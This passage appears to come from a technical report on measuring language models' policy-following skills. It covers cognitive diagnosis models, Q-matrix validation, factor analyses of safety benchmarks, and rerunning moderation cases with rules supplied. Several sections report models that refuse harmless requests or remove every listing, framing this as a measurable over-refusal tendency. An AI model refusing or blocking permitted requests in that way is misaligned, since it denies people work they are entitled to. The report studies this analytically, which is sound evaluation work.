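Section scores could probably have produced much of the gain in accuracy. The one-scale method always picks the same language model, which solved 53.0% of the questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, while the strongest model overall solved 37.5%. Using the one-scale pick for MATH and the graduate-level science questions, and the strongest model for the rest, would have scored about 64.1%. This rule was chosen after seeing the results, but it needs two language models and no skill profile.

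A skill profile is more useful when few answers are available. From 100 randomly chosen answers by a new language model, SkillEval estimated the model's five benchmark scores with an average error of 6.1 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for counting right answers. When each question was chosen based on the model's earlier answers, SkillEval needed only 20 answers to reach the same error. With 500 random answers, the two methods were nearly the same, with an error of 4.9 points for SkillEval and 5.2 for counting.

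Skill profiles don't generalize to skills that the test didn't cover. When the researchers left IFEval and another benchmark out of the training data, routing on IFEval fell to 41.0%, below the 43.7% for choosing at random. IFEval is the closest of the five benchmarks to policy following, so an operator shouldn't expect a profile built from mathematics and science to predict how well a language model will follow a written policy.

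### Comparisons that are too easy

A high AUC doesn't necessarily mean a profile has captured differences between language models. Zhang and colleagues report AUCs of 0.80 to 0.89 for new items in the same mathematics benchmark, and 0.77 to 0.86 when they estimated abilities on one benchmark and predicted answers on another. The total score and one-scale item response theory both had an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

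The setup made this result almost inevitable. The researchers gave every new item the same difficulty and calculated AUC separately for each language model. A total score of 60% then predicts a 60% chance of success on every item, so it can't rank a model's likely successes above its likely failures. The profile could vary its prediction with the skills an item needed. If nearly all models do worse at geometry than arithmetic, using that difference alone would raise the profile's AUC, even if the models all had the same strengths and weaknesses.

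SkillEval's test on new language models suggests how large this effect can be. Using one average profile for all of them gave an AUC of 0.68, and individual profiles based on all 7,618 available answers raised it only to 0.69. A fairer baseline for the mathematics profiles would combine the total score with the average difficulty of each topic.

Zhang and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on this comparison. Nineteen of their abilities had more than ten items in each of the three benchmarks, and the estimates for 14 of them had rank correlations above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks. It is encouraging that different items produced similar rankings, but a language model that is better at everything would also rank highly each time. The correlations would be stronger evidence for separate skills if they persisted after adjusting for the total score.

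The problem with the financial study is that Kuang and colleagues tested its framework, FinCDM, by reconstructing the same answers they had used to build the profiles. FinCDM reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.78 and 0.83 for two neural alternatives tested the same way. Reproducing known answers is easier than predicting new ones, especially with 70 concepts and only three questions written for each.

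A check of two concepts that Claude 3.5 supposedly lacked found that it had answered all six questions wrong. Five auditing experts largely agreed on which concepts the questions tested, which supports the questions' labels. But the section scores, 0 out of 3 for each concept, were enough to find both without a diagnosis model. Claude 3.5 got 74% of the whole test right. A model with a 74% chance of answering each question correctly, and no particular weakness, would still get all three questions wrong on about one concept in 57. One or two such concepts are therefore weak evidence of a gap in its knowledge.

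Some of the study's total scores and skill profiles are hard to reconcile. By the study's threshold, GLM4 mastered 40 concepts with 63% of its answers right, while one version of Doubao mastered 34 with 84% right. This could happen if GLM4's errors were concentrated in a few concepts and Doubao's were spread across many. An operator choosing between the two models should look at their answers before relying on the concept counts.

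For competition mathematics, Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.96 between a language model's average mastery and its plain accuracy. This supports the estimates, but it also means that averaging the 28 skills into one number adds very little. Any new information must be in the differences between skills. For example, DeepSeek language models had an average mastery of 0.58 for common divisors and 0.20 for vector operations, while Qwen models were between about 0.55 and 0.75 on nearly every skill. The next step would be to check whether these mastery estimates predict failures on new vector problems better than a plain score on the old ones.

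### What safety scores have in common

Researchers have also looked for separate abilities in safety benchmarks, mostly without deciding in advance which abilities each item requires. They use factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together across language models and describes each group by one underlying scale, called a factor.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed eight safety benchmarks, using the 134 language models that had a valid score on every item. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Benchmarks of general ability seem to be more alike. Arda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a single factor explained 79% of the variance across six of them.

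The three safety factors each have their own group of benchmarks:

- *Refusal strictness* covers HarmBench and two other sets of harmful requests, along with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Language models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard.
- *Truthfulness* covers TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests. It was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
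- *Contextual harm* covers AdvBench and a benchmark of health questions. Its correlation with refusal strictness was 0.65.

An average of all eight benchmarks would hide the conflict within the refusal factor. A language model could raise its average by refusing more requests of every kind, because more benchmarks reward refusing than answering. However, the data don't clearly favour three factors over two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their factor names only summarise which benchmarks group together.

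Refusal strictness is a tendency, not a policy-following skill, and having more of it isn't always better. Suppose an evaluator splits the marketplace's interaction items into those whose correct decision is "allow" and those whose correct decision is "remove". A language model that removes everything gets all the "remove" items right and all the "allow" items wrong, while one with the interaction skill does well on both groups. In a pool of language models that differ mainly in how readily they remove listings, scores on the two groups would be negatively correlated, like scores on HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, and factor analysis would find a strictness factor.

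The safety benchmarks also mostly test behavior that developers have trained into their language models, whereas a policy item supplies its own rules. A very strict model might refuse to discuss knives but still be able to work out that an exception overrides a ban. Factor analysis would be unlikely to isolate that ability anyway if the models that have it also tend to have identification and sufficiency judgment, because it groups correlated skills into the same factor.

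*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a diagnosis because it fixed the groups of items in advance. It audits HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that reduces several benchmarks to one score. Four of the leaderboard's datasets test whether a language model refuses harmful requests. In three of them, almost every model passed almost every item, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%, so those three could barely distinguish one model from another.

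The fourth dataset was HarmBench, with answers from 81 language models to 398 items. Stewart and colleagues compared a single ability scale with separate scales for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. On held-out answers, the three scales had a log-loss of 0.258, and the best single scale had 0.322. This means the three scales gave a typical answer a probability of roughly 77%, compared with 72% for the single scale. The copyright items differed most clearly from the rest, perhaps because reproducing a song depends on having memorised it. Without them, two scales still predicted answers better than one, but by a smaller margin.

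Both sides of this comparison could adjust for item difficulty, which makes it much fairer than the comparison in the mathematics study. But each item belongs to exactly one group, so the three scales are close to three section scores corrected for difficulty. The audit is good evidence for reporting those groups separately, though it doesn't test whether a profile can explain results on items that need several skills at once.

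The single score also distorted comparisons between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's language models on overall refusal ability, the two developers' models still had different pass rates on 13 items. When they matched the models on ability within each of the three groups of items, pass rates differed on only one item. The overall score had combined different kinds of refusal. However, matching within a group could also hide real differences between the developers.

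Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) looked for shared abilities in 100 open language models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Using no information about each benchmark's purpose, the method found two main scales, which correspond to general reasoning and safety. BBQ, a test of social bias usually classed as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and only about 0.06 in absolute value with safety. One BBQ question, about a grandfather and grandson booking a ride, requires keeping track of who did what. A low BBQ score could therefore reflect poor reading rather than prejudice.

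BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-back answers, compared with 70% for a method that assumed a language model would do as well on each question as on the benchmark as a whole. That method ignored question difficulty, so an unknown part of the nine-point gain comes from accounting for it rather than from modeling two abilities. Ai2 found that the plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT for ranking language models on new questions.

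None of these analyses used identification, interaction and sufficiency as skills, and as of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a diagnosis model with skills of this kind to a policy-following benchmark. A good starting point would be SafePyramid, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly the same average but different scores by level. The best guess, based on other subjects, is that a policy-following profile would easily beat the total score, but that beating well-chosen section scores would be hard.

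### What to publish beside the total

An evaluator should keep the total score and publish how many items of each type went into it. The tie between A and B at 36 out of 60 depends on the test having ten items of each type. If half the sufficiency-only items became interaction-only items, we would expect A to score 33 and B to score 39, with no change in either model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ask evaluators to justify the weights in any combined score. For the marketplace, the natural weights are the shares of each kind of case in its real listings.

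The six section scores come next, written as counts ("3 out of 10") to show how short the sections are. Splitting each section's score by whether the correct decision is to remove or allow would also reveal a language model that removes or allows everything. If nearly every language model passes a section, the evaluator should mark it as too easy to distinguish between them. Otherwise, the high scores will look like evidence of a skill that the section can no longer measure.

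The profile should give a probability for each skill, with a blank where the answers can't show whether the model has the skill. It should also flag any probability that depends on the formula for combining skills, as A's probabilities for identification and sufficiency did after six answers. Writing that result as 1, 0, 1 would hide both the uncertainty and the disagreement between formulas.

Alongside the profile, the evaluator should report the log-loss of predictions made from the total score, the section scores and the profile. All three should be tested on the same held-back items and allowed to adjust for item difficulty. If the profile predicts no better than the section scores, it is better to publish the section scores, unless the profile has correctly predicted the effect of a repair. The held-back items should include some that combine skills in ways the original test didn't,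 because a profile is most useful for predicting results on those.

Finally, other people need the Q-matrix and each language model's answer to each item to check any of this. Stewart and colleagues could audit HELM Safety only because its operators publish results item by item. Publishing this information carries a risk, which Ai2 acknowledges for its own method. Someone who knows which safety questions are the most informative could remove them and leave a weaker test that an unsafe language model would pass. A marketplace faces a similar risk from sellers who study its test cases. It could publish the answers under item numbers, with the Q-matrix and a few sample items, and show the full text of the items only to auditors.

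## Testing each skill directly

An evaluator can use a skill profile to predict which kind of help will improve a model's decisions. If A lacks only the interaction skill, it should handle exceptions well once someone else has worked out how the rules combine. The evaluator can test this prediction by rerunning the same case with one step done for the model and checking whether the decision improves. Unlike a pupil who sees a question twice, a model in a fresh session doesn't remember the first attempt, as long as the evaluator turns off any feature that carries information between sessions.

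### The same knife four times

For example, a marketplace item about a chef's knife from a seller whose verification status is blank requires all three skills. The evaluator runs it in four versions. The last three columns give the chance that A (which lacks interaction), B (which lacks sufficiency judgment) and D (which lacks identification) answer correctly under DINA, with a slip probability of 0.10 and a guess probability of 0.30.

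| Version | What changes | Skills still needed | Correct decision | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full task | Nothing | All three | Ask | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rules supplied | A note that the listing triggers rule 1, and also rule 2 if the seller is verified | Interaction, sufficiency | Ask | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Interactions resolved | A note that the policy comes down to "allow if the seller is verified, otherwise remove" | Sufficiency | Ask | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
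| Missing fact restored | No note, but the record now gives the status as "verified" | Identification, interaction | Allow | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A, B and D fail the full task equally often. D recovers once it gets the rules, A only when the note also combines them, and B only when the missing fact is restored. On ten such cases, supplying the rules should raise D's score by 60 percentage points on average, with a 95% margin of error of about 34 points, so even a test this short would probably detect the effect.

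Restoring the fact changes the correct decision, so a language model that allows everything would seem to recover. The evaluator should restore the fact once as "verified" and once as "unverified", and check that the model decides correctly in both cases.

The four versions don't separate every profile. A language model with only sufficiency judgment would produce the same results as A, because the note that resolves the interaction also makes finding the rules unnecessary. The evaluator can separate the two by combining changes. Supplying the rules and restoring the fact produces an item that tests only interaction. Restoring the fact and rewriting the policy as one rule, with the exception built in, produces an item that tests only identification. One case can thus yield a single-skill item for each skill, which DINA also needs for identifiability.

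It's better to rerun every case than only the ones the language model failed. Rerunning only the failures costs less, but with a guess of 0.30, up to three in ten of them would turn into right answers when rerun without the note, so the evaluator would credit the note for changes due to chance. It's also better to run some cases twice without any change to see how often the decision varies by chance.

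The contents of the note matter too. *Beyond Similarity* (2026), a paper on choosing which rules to put in a prompt, distinguishes rules that apply to a task from rules that are merely relevant to it. Supplying the applicable rules gave a score of 68.2%, compared with 63.6% for the relevant rules and 63.5% for all the rules.

Help can also lower performance. *τ²-Bench* (2025) reran customer-service tasks with the required sequence of actions given to the agent, which left it mainly the job of working with the customer. With this plan, both GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse when the policy was rewritten as a workflow than they did with the original policy. So if a note doesn't help, the language model may still lack the skill, and the note may have caused a new problem.

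### RuleTrek's three settings

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RuleTrek*, came close to running this procedure on a large scale. Their 240 cases cover tax, game rules, procurement, cybersecurity, software policies and the PostgreSQL database. The facts of each case are spread over several files, which the language model has to search. Eleven language models took the cases in three settings:

- *Identification*: the language model reads the original rule documents and lists the rules the question requires and the links between them. It doesn't have to answer the question.
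- *Deduction*: it gets a checked list of those rules and links instead of the documents, and answers the question.
- *Full task*: it gets the documents without the list, and answers the question.

In one tax case, a person had a short-term loss of $5,000 and a long-term gain of $35,000. A rule requires combining the two first, which gives a net gain of $30,000. In the full task, Qwen3.8-Flash never found this rule, treated the loss as the net gain and calculated a tax of $16,564. When given the rule, the model combined the amounts and got the correct tax, $15,644.

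A case about a fantasy game shows a failure that supplying the rules might not fix. A protective spell saves a character from the first fatal injury and then ends. Qwen3.8-Flash found that rule in the full task but treated the spell as still active after its first use, so it got the character's later injuries wrong.

The table shows the scores of GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the 11 language models on all three averages.

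| | Cases | Identification | Deduction | Full task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 48 | 65.4 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| Games | 45 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| Procurement | 42 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 26.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 38 | 64.8 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Software policy | 37 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 59.3 |
| PostgreSQL | 30 | 47.3 | 25.2 | 25.5 |
| **All** | **240** | **62.5** | **60.4** | **55.3** |

Supplying the rules raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 16 points in procurement and by almost nothing in tax or PostgreSQL. In tax, the model evidently finds the rules it needs on its own. In PostgreSQL, it fails about as often with the rules as without them, so a better search tool would probably not help much. An operator looking only at the overall gain of five points would miss these differences. The procurement gain was smaller for the other ten language models, whose scores changed by −2 to +13 points.

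Yuan and colleagues also labelled each of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures on the full task by its earliest decisive error, and 54.9% were errors in choosing rules. These errors occurred in between a fifth and a quarter of all attempts, yet supplying the rules raised the score by only five points. Most of those attempts would presumably have failed later anyway. Labelling the first error can therefore greatly overstate what an operator would gain by fixing it, and a rerun with the fix in place gives a better estimate.

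The deduction setting gives the model a list of rules, so it doesn't have to search for them. The list also shows which rules override or depend on others, which leaves the model less to work out about how the rules interact. The benchmark has no setting that isolates rule interaction. It also has no cases with missing facts, because reviewers made sure that each question had exactly one answer.

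*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) supplies rules without marking the links between them, and each of its 96 questions requires five rules. MiniMax-M2.7 scored 40.5 out of 100 when the prompt contained only those five and 25.4 when it contained 200, so it lost about 15 points to the difficulty of finding the right rules and about 60 to other problems. Even with only the necessary rules in the prompt, it cited just 85% of them. Across 11 language models, 57% of the answers that cited every necessary rule still mishandled an exception or a conflict. *TellOnce* (2026) reports a similar limit for coding agents. Giving them only the rules relevant to a task, instead of all the rules they had learned, reduced violations by just 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points.

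### Whether the full task needs every skill at once

DINA assumes that solving an item takes all its required skills together. RuleTrek seems to offer a test of this. If the full task required two independent successes, finding the rules and then applying them, GPT-6.1 Sol's scores of 62.5% and 60.4% on those steps would predict about 38% on the full task. It actually scores 55.3%. In tax, the predicted score is 57% and the actual score is 86%. In games, the model scores higher on the full task than on deduction alone, which shouldn't happen if supplying the rules only makes the task easier.

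These scores can't support the conclusion that the two skills compensate for each other, because the identification score is a grade, not a pass rate. A language model judge gives one grade from 0 to 100 for the list of rules and another for the links between them, and the score is their average. A language model that finds the decisive rules but mislabels several links gets a mediocre score but may still answer the question correctly.

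For the other two scores, a wrong answer gets zero and a right answer gets a grade for its reasoning. A score of 60 could mean 60% right answers with perfect reasoning, or 75% right answers with an average grade of 80. So some of the difference between deduction and the full task may come from better-documented reasoning rather than more right answers.

Multiplying the success rates also assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the other, but some cases are harder than others at both steps. Suppose every case requires both steps, and half the cases are easy, with a 95% chance of success at each step, while half are hard, with a 30% chance. Each step then succeeds 62.5% of the time, and multiplying those rates gives 39%. But both steps succeed in 90% of the easy cases and 9% of the hard ones, or about 50% overall.

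The reversal in games is also small, at 2.8 points, when each of the 45 cases counts for 2.2. In games, only three of the 11 language models did better on the full task than with the rules supplied, and all 11 had higher average scores over the whole benchmark with the rules supplied.

A sharper test would score each answer only as right or wrong and use a language model that fails the single-skill versions for both identification and interaction. The evaluator gives the model cases that require both skills, first unchanged, then with the rules supplied, then with the interactions resolved as well. DINA predicts success rates of 30%, 30% and 90%, because supplying the rules doesn't help a model that can't combine them. An additive formula predicts 30%, 60% and 90%. With 50 cases, DINA predicts about 15 right answers in the second version and the additive formula about 30, so testing one model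 could be enough to choose between them for that kind of case. Choosing by statistical fit would take a large pool of models.

### One rule at a time

In SafePyramid, Zhang and colleagues also compared language models' scores on the same cases under two conditions, one using whole policies and the other using the variant that gathers the relevant context and asks about one rule at a time. The table gives matching rates, which average four scoring methods ranging from one that requires an exact match to one that allows small errors.

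| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 56.8 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 65.3 | 64.7 | 27.2 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 70.7 | 56.8 | 32.9 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 64.5 | 69.9 | 32.1 | 55.5 |

The guard model improves a lot, especially at level 1, where exceptions and conditional rules first appear. It can apply an exception reasonably well when the exception appears next to the rule it modifies, but it can hardly do so when given the whole policy. An operator could keep this guard model and change how they present the policy to it.

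GPT-5.5's average barely changes, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that frontier language models have less trouble processing a full policy. That is true on average, but GPT-5.5 loses six points at level 0 and gains 13 at level 1. With the relevant context gathered for it, the model does better on policies with exceptions than on those without. This fits the earlier calculation that policy length alone could explain its decline between these levels, and it is evidence against a weakness in interaction. Level 2, which uses invented terminology, remains as hard as before.

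The loss at level 0 is harder to explain. The rules there are independent, so judging them separately should be at least as easy as judging them together. Perhaps the rest of the policy helps GPT-5.5 judge how strictly to read a rule, or a question about a single rule makes it too likely to report a violation. The whole-policy and single-rule results also cover slightly different cases because the scores leave out refusals. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of cases with the whole policy and 2.1% with single rules.

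Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) went further in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* and took all the reasoning away from the language model. They had Claude Opus 4.7 translate each policy into formal logic once. The language model under test then extracted the facts from each query, and a conventional program called a solver worked out the decision. This raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on airline baggage fees from 38% to 100%. On workplace conduct rules such as a ban on working while drunk, where there is little to combine, accuracy went from 95% to 96%.

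This pattern would be expected if the difficulty with baggage fees was combining rules, but the solver also did the arithmetic and spared the language model from reading the policy, so the gain can't be credited to easier rule combination alone. On income tax, all four language models, which ranged from 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, scored exactly 31% with the solver. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translated policies have gaps, which probably explains the identical scores. An evaluator who assumed the translation was correct would have blamed the language models' fact-finding.

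### What a written justification adds

An evaluator could ask the language model to explain its decision and look for the fault in the explanation, instead of rerunning the case. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) score both the decision and its stated grounds in *RGDT-Bench*. They collected 86,784 responses from six language models to questions about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. A language model extracted the claims in each response, and a program compared them with a reference.

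The comparison covers four parts of the justification. *Rule use* is whether the response relies on the right rules, and *aggregation* is whether it combines all the necessary conditions correctly. These roughly correspond to identification and interaction, respectively. *Condition* is whether it judges each condition correctly, including those the facts leave unresolved, which is part of sufficiency judgment. *Evidence* is whether the facts it cites support those judgments.

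On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions had incomplete grounds, ranging from 24.8% for the best language model to 76.7% for the worst. In an example from the paper, two responses correctly reject a claim. One cites a missed deadline but overlooks a valid waiver of that deadline. The other recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover it. A score based on decisions alone would be the same for both responses, but the language model that overlooked the waiver would probably reject a similar claim even if the policy covered it.

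Incomplete grounds can still justify a decision. Suppose a language model removes an unverified seller's listing for a hunting blade "because only verified sellers may list knives of any kind". This reason is sufficient, but it would be incomplete under a reference that also requires a judgment about whether the blade is a kitchen knife. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is stricter than a sufficient proof. When they explicitly asked for every condition, rule and piece of evidence, the share of correct decisions with incomplete grounds fell by only one or two percentage points, so loose instructions don't seem to be the main cause of the incomplete grounds.

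Even a complete justification doesn't show how the language model reached its decision. It is more text from the same system, and Zhao and colleagues themselves distinguish the stated support for a decision from the factors that caused it. A language model that removes every knife could still write a fluent paragraph about an unverified seller. The justification does help the evaluator decide what to test next. If the language model says it removed a chef's knife because the seller was unverified, the evaluator can change the status to "verified" and run the case again. If the model still removes the knife, the seller's status wasn't decisive. If it now allows the knife, the status mattered, though perhaps not in the way the justification described.

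### Changing the evidence

*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes INTERPACT, a method that systematically edits evidence to train language models to recognise when it is decisive. The method starts with a case whose conditions and decision are known. It then removes, reverses, replaces, weakens or strengthens one piece of evidence, while keeping the rules and the other conditions fixed. A language model judges whether the edited condition now holds, and the logic of the rule determines the new decision.

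An edit may leave the condition as it was, change the condition but not the decision, or change both. For example, changing a seller from verified to unverified changes the decision about a chef's knife but not about a hunting blade, which the ban covers either way. A language model with the relevant skills should change its answer for the chef's knife and keep it for the hunting blade. The method also includes edits that should never change the decision, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions.

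This method extends contrast pairs by also testing changes that shouldn't matter. A language model that reacts to every change in verification status would do well on ordinary contrast pairs about chef's knives but fail on the hunting blade, where verification status shouldn't affect the answer.

INTERPACT's purpose was to train a small language model to judge, from the original case alone, whether changing a piece of evidence could change the decision. The model was right in 68.3% of 207 test cases, compared with 59% for always answering "no". On the harmless edits, a version that compared the case before and after the edit predicted a changed decision 6.3 percentage points more often than a rival method did. The edits are worth copying in an evaluation, but the trained model isn't accurate enough to choose them. The marketplace evaluator doesn't need it anyway, since they can work through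 the rules by hand for each edited fact.

### Checking an inferred profile

A direct test with 20 cases in four versions (the full task and one version for each skill) takes 80 answers from a language model and doesn't require any other language models. A diagnosis from the 60-item test takes fewer answers per language model but needs a pool of language models to estimate the slips and guesses. Preparing the notes for the direct test takes little extra work if the evaluator has already traced each answer to its rules when checking the key. The number of runs can grow quickly for long policies. Asking about one rule at a time takes about 29 questions for an average SafePyramid case at level 1.

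A direct test compares versions of the same case, so differences in topic and difficulty largely cancel out and the effect of a note is easier to detect. But 20 cases in four versions cover fewer situations than 60 separately written items, and the evaluator shouldn't count the 80 versions as independent evidence. A diagnosis model also makes better use of existing answers, which helps when the evaluator can't run the language models again.

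A direct test doesn't require a formula for combining skills or estimates from other language models, but it is valid only if the note removes the intended burden and nothing else. A diagnosis that uses rules-supplied items makes the same assumption, so agreement between the two methods can't prove that combining rules in a short note is the same skill as combining them across a long policy. Versions that leave the policy intact, such as those that only restore a missing fact, are less exposed to this problem.

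The evaluator can compute profiles for all the language models from one set of items, then check those profiles by testing a few of the models directly. The direct tests should use new cases, because rerunning the original items would repeat any accidents that shaped the diagnosis. The evaluator should also write down the predictions from each profile before running the tests.

To test A, the evaluator can use 20 new cases that require identification and interaction and have complete records. A's profile implies about 6 right answers on the full task, still about 6 with the rules supplied, and about 18 with the interactions resolved. If supplying the rules alone raises the score to 18, the profile is wrong, because A can combine rules but was failing to find the exceptions. The evaluator should then reread the items that suggested A lacked the interaction skill, since they may have required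 a search that the annotators overlooked.

The evaluator can then repeat this for a dozen language models that each seem to lack one skill, and count how often the profile correctly predicts which change helps most. Guessing at random would be right a third of the time. A stronger baseline is to predict from each language model's lowest single-skill section score. If the profiles do no better than that, the evaluator has little reason to fit a diagnosis model to these items.

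## How a diagnosis goes wrong and how to notice

DINA produces a profile even when its assumptions fail, such as when the Q-matrix is wrong or the language model gives the same answer to every item, and the profile may look very certain. Most of these faults leave signs in the answers, and an evaluator who knows these signs can usually find the cause by rereading a few items or running a few more.

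### A requirement that nobody tagged

A verified seller lists a 30 cm slicing knife. The correct decision is to remove it, because the marketplace's fourth rule bans blades over 25 cm. Suppose two annotators stop reading at that rule, miss the exception for kitchen knives that the listing also triggers, and give the item the row 1, 0, 0. The row should be 1, 1, 0, because a language model has to work out that the fourth rule overrides the exception.

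Suppose 100 language models answer the item, and its true slip and guess are 0.10 and 0.30.

| Skills the language models have | Number | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and interaction | 40 | 36 |
| Identification but not interaction | 20 | 6 |
| Interaction but not identification | 10 | 3 |
| Neither | 30 | 9 |

With the correct row, 40 language models have the required skills and 4 of them fail, so the slip is 0.10. With the wrong row, 60 seem to have the required skills and 18 of them fail, so the slip appears to be 0.30. The guess stays at 0.30. The opposite mistake affects the guess. If an item needs only identification but the annotators also tag interaction, the 20 language models in the second row of the table count as lacking a required skill. They mostly answer correctly, so the guess appears to be 0.50.

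In *The effects of Q-Matrix misspecification on parameter estimates and classification accuracy*, Rupp and Templin (2008) changed one entry in every row of a four-skill Q-matrix and found the same two effects. DINA also misclassified many of the test-takers whose combination of skills no longer appeared in the matrix.

The damage to a profile can be large if the evaluator has fixed the slip at 0.10 for all items of a type, which a small pool may require. Language model A, which lacks interaction, would normally get nine of the ten identification items right, which gives odds of about 2,800 to 1 that it has identification. If three of the ten also need interaction without the evaluator knowing, A will get about seven right, and the odds fall to 6 to 1.

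### Letting the answers correct the Q-matrix

De la Torre and Chiu (2015), in *A General Method of Empirical Q-matrix Validation*, proposed an index that searches for wrong rows systematically. For each possible row, it groups the test-takers by which of that row's skills they have and measures how much the groups' success rates differ:

index = Σ w × (p − p̄)²

Here w is a group's share of the test-takers, p is its success rate on the item and p̄ is the overall success rate. For the slicing knife, p̄ is 0.54. The row 1, 1, 0 gives an index of 0.4 × (0.90 − 0.54)² + 0.6 × (0.30 − 0.54)² = 0.0864. Under the annotators' row, the groups with and without identification have success rates of 0.70 and 0.30, which gives a lower index of 0.0384.

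A row with more skills can never have a lower index than a row with some of the same skills, so choosing the highest index would tag everything. The usual procedure, which the online guide *Q-matrix validation using the PVAF method* sets out, divides each row's index by the index for the row with every skill. It then picks the row with the fewest 1s whose ratio exceeds 0.95. If sufficiency is unrelated to the other two skills in this pool, the ratios are as follows:

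| Row | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.00 |
| 1, 0, 0 or 1, 0, 1 | 0.44 |
| 0, 1, 0 or 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |

The procedure correctly picks 1, 1, 0, but the calculation started from a table of which language models have which skills. A real evaluator has no such table and has to use the diagnosis model to infer the skills from the same answers, using the Q-matrix that the procedure is supposed to check.

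De la Torre and Chiu (2016), in *On the Consistency of Q-Matrix Estimation*, replied to a commentary that raised this problem. They argue that a few wrong rows do little harm because the correct rows outweigh them in determining the profiles. They accept that an unusual combination of errors could still distort the result. They also doubt that repeating the procedure always leads to the true matrix, since it may reach a wrong one that produces no further changes.

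The defence is reasonable for scattered mistakes, but it doesn't cover consistent ones, which are a serious possibility because policy annotators work from shared instructions. For example, annotators might all treat reading an exception as part of finding the rules, and so tag every item with an exception as identification alone. The diagnosis model would then count interaction failures as identification failures, and the index would be calculated from those mistaken groups.

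The 0.95 cutoff is also a matter of judgment. It worked best in de la Torre and Chiu's simulations, but the commentary recommends a cutoff that rises with the number of test-takers, 1 − 1/ln(n). This formula gives 0.81 for 200 people and 0.87 for 2,000, and reaches 0.95 only at about 500 million. An evaluator can be more confident in a correction when both cutoffs give the same row, as they do for the slicing knife.

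Studies in education have experts review the changes that the index suggests. *The Development of an Instrument for Longitudinal Learning Diagnosis* used three parallel tests of arithmetic with rational numbers. The only suggested changes were to item 9, which in one test was "Which number minus 7 is equal to −10?" These changes would have added three skills to the item in two of the tests and one skill in the third. The experts rejected them because the question clearly didn't require those skills. *Measuring students’ learning progressions in energy using cognitive diagnostic models* split its data to guard against chance results. It revised the matrix using one half of the data and expert reviews, then checked the revision on the other half.

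Sometimes the evidence supports adding a skill. Sun and Yin (*Beyond retrofitting*, 2026) compared the specifications of an English reading test with expert judgments, students' spoken accounts of how they solved the items, and the answers of 642 test-takers. They found that one section tested the ability to search a text for information, a skill missing from the original specifications.

With language models, the evaluator can check the diagnosis without relying on the old answers by rerunning the slicing-knife case with a note that resolves the interaction. If models that find rules well now succeed, the item probably did require resolving the interaction.

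### Items that share more than a skill

Five interaction items may all use the same 30-page policy. A language model that misreads a definition on page two could fail all five, and DINA would count five separate failures of interaction.

To find such groups, the evaluator scores each answer 1 or 0 and subtracts the diagnosis model's predicted probability of success to get a residual. If the predicted probability is 0.90, the residual is 0.10 for a correct answer and −0.90 for a wrong one. If the skills explain everything that two items have in common, the items' residuals should be almost uncorrelated across language models.

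Suppose 50 language models have the skills that two items require, and five of them fail each item. If the failures are independent, an average of 0.5 models should fail both items. If four models fail both, the correlation between the failures is (0.08 − 0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90) = 0.78, and the two items provide little more evidence than one.

Researchers often summarise all the pairs in one figure. The energy study, for example, used the average absolute correlation of the residuals as one of its measures of fit. Such an average can hide a problem with one policy. Sixty items form 1,770 pairs, and five items from one policy form only ten of them. If those ten pairs had a correlation of 0.5, they would raise the average by less than 0.003. By comparison, chance alone produces an average of about 0.06 with 192 language models.

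It is better to compare the item pairs that share a policy, a template or a long context, as a group, with the pairs that don't. Judging pairs one at a time is unreliable because dozens of the 1,770 will look suspicious by chance. With only 11 language models, residual correlations are of little use, and related models can produce them even when the items have nothing in common.

The remedy depends on why the items are correlated. If they share an untagged skill, the correlation should persist when the evaluator rewrites one of them with a different policy, and the Q-matrix needs correcting. If the correlation disappears, the shared text caused it, and the evaluator can write fewer items per policy or score the five items together as one result. If the items have only their length in common, the evaluator can shorten the policy without changing the relevant rules to see whether the language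 models were struggling with long texts.

### Skills that come in degrees

A language model that handles 65% of exceptions correctly is hard to describe with a 1 (has the skill) or a 0 (lacks it). The value DINA assigns may depend on the other language models in the pool.

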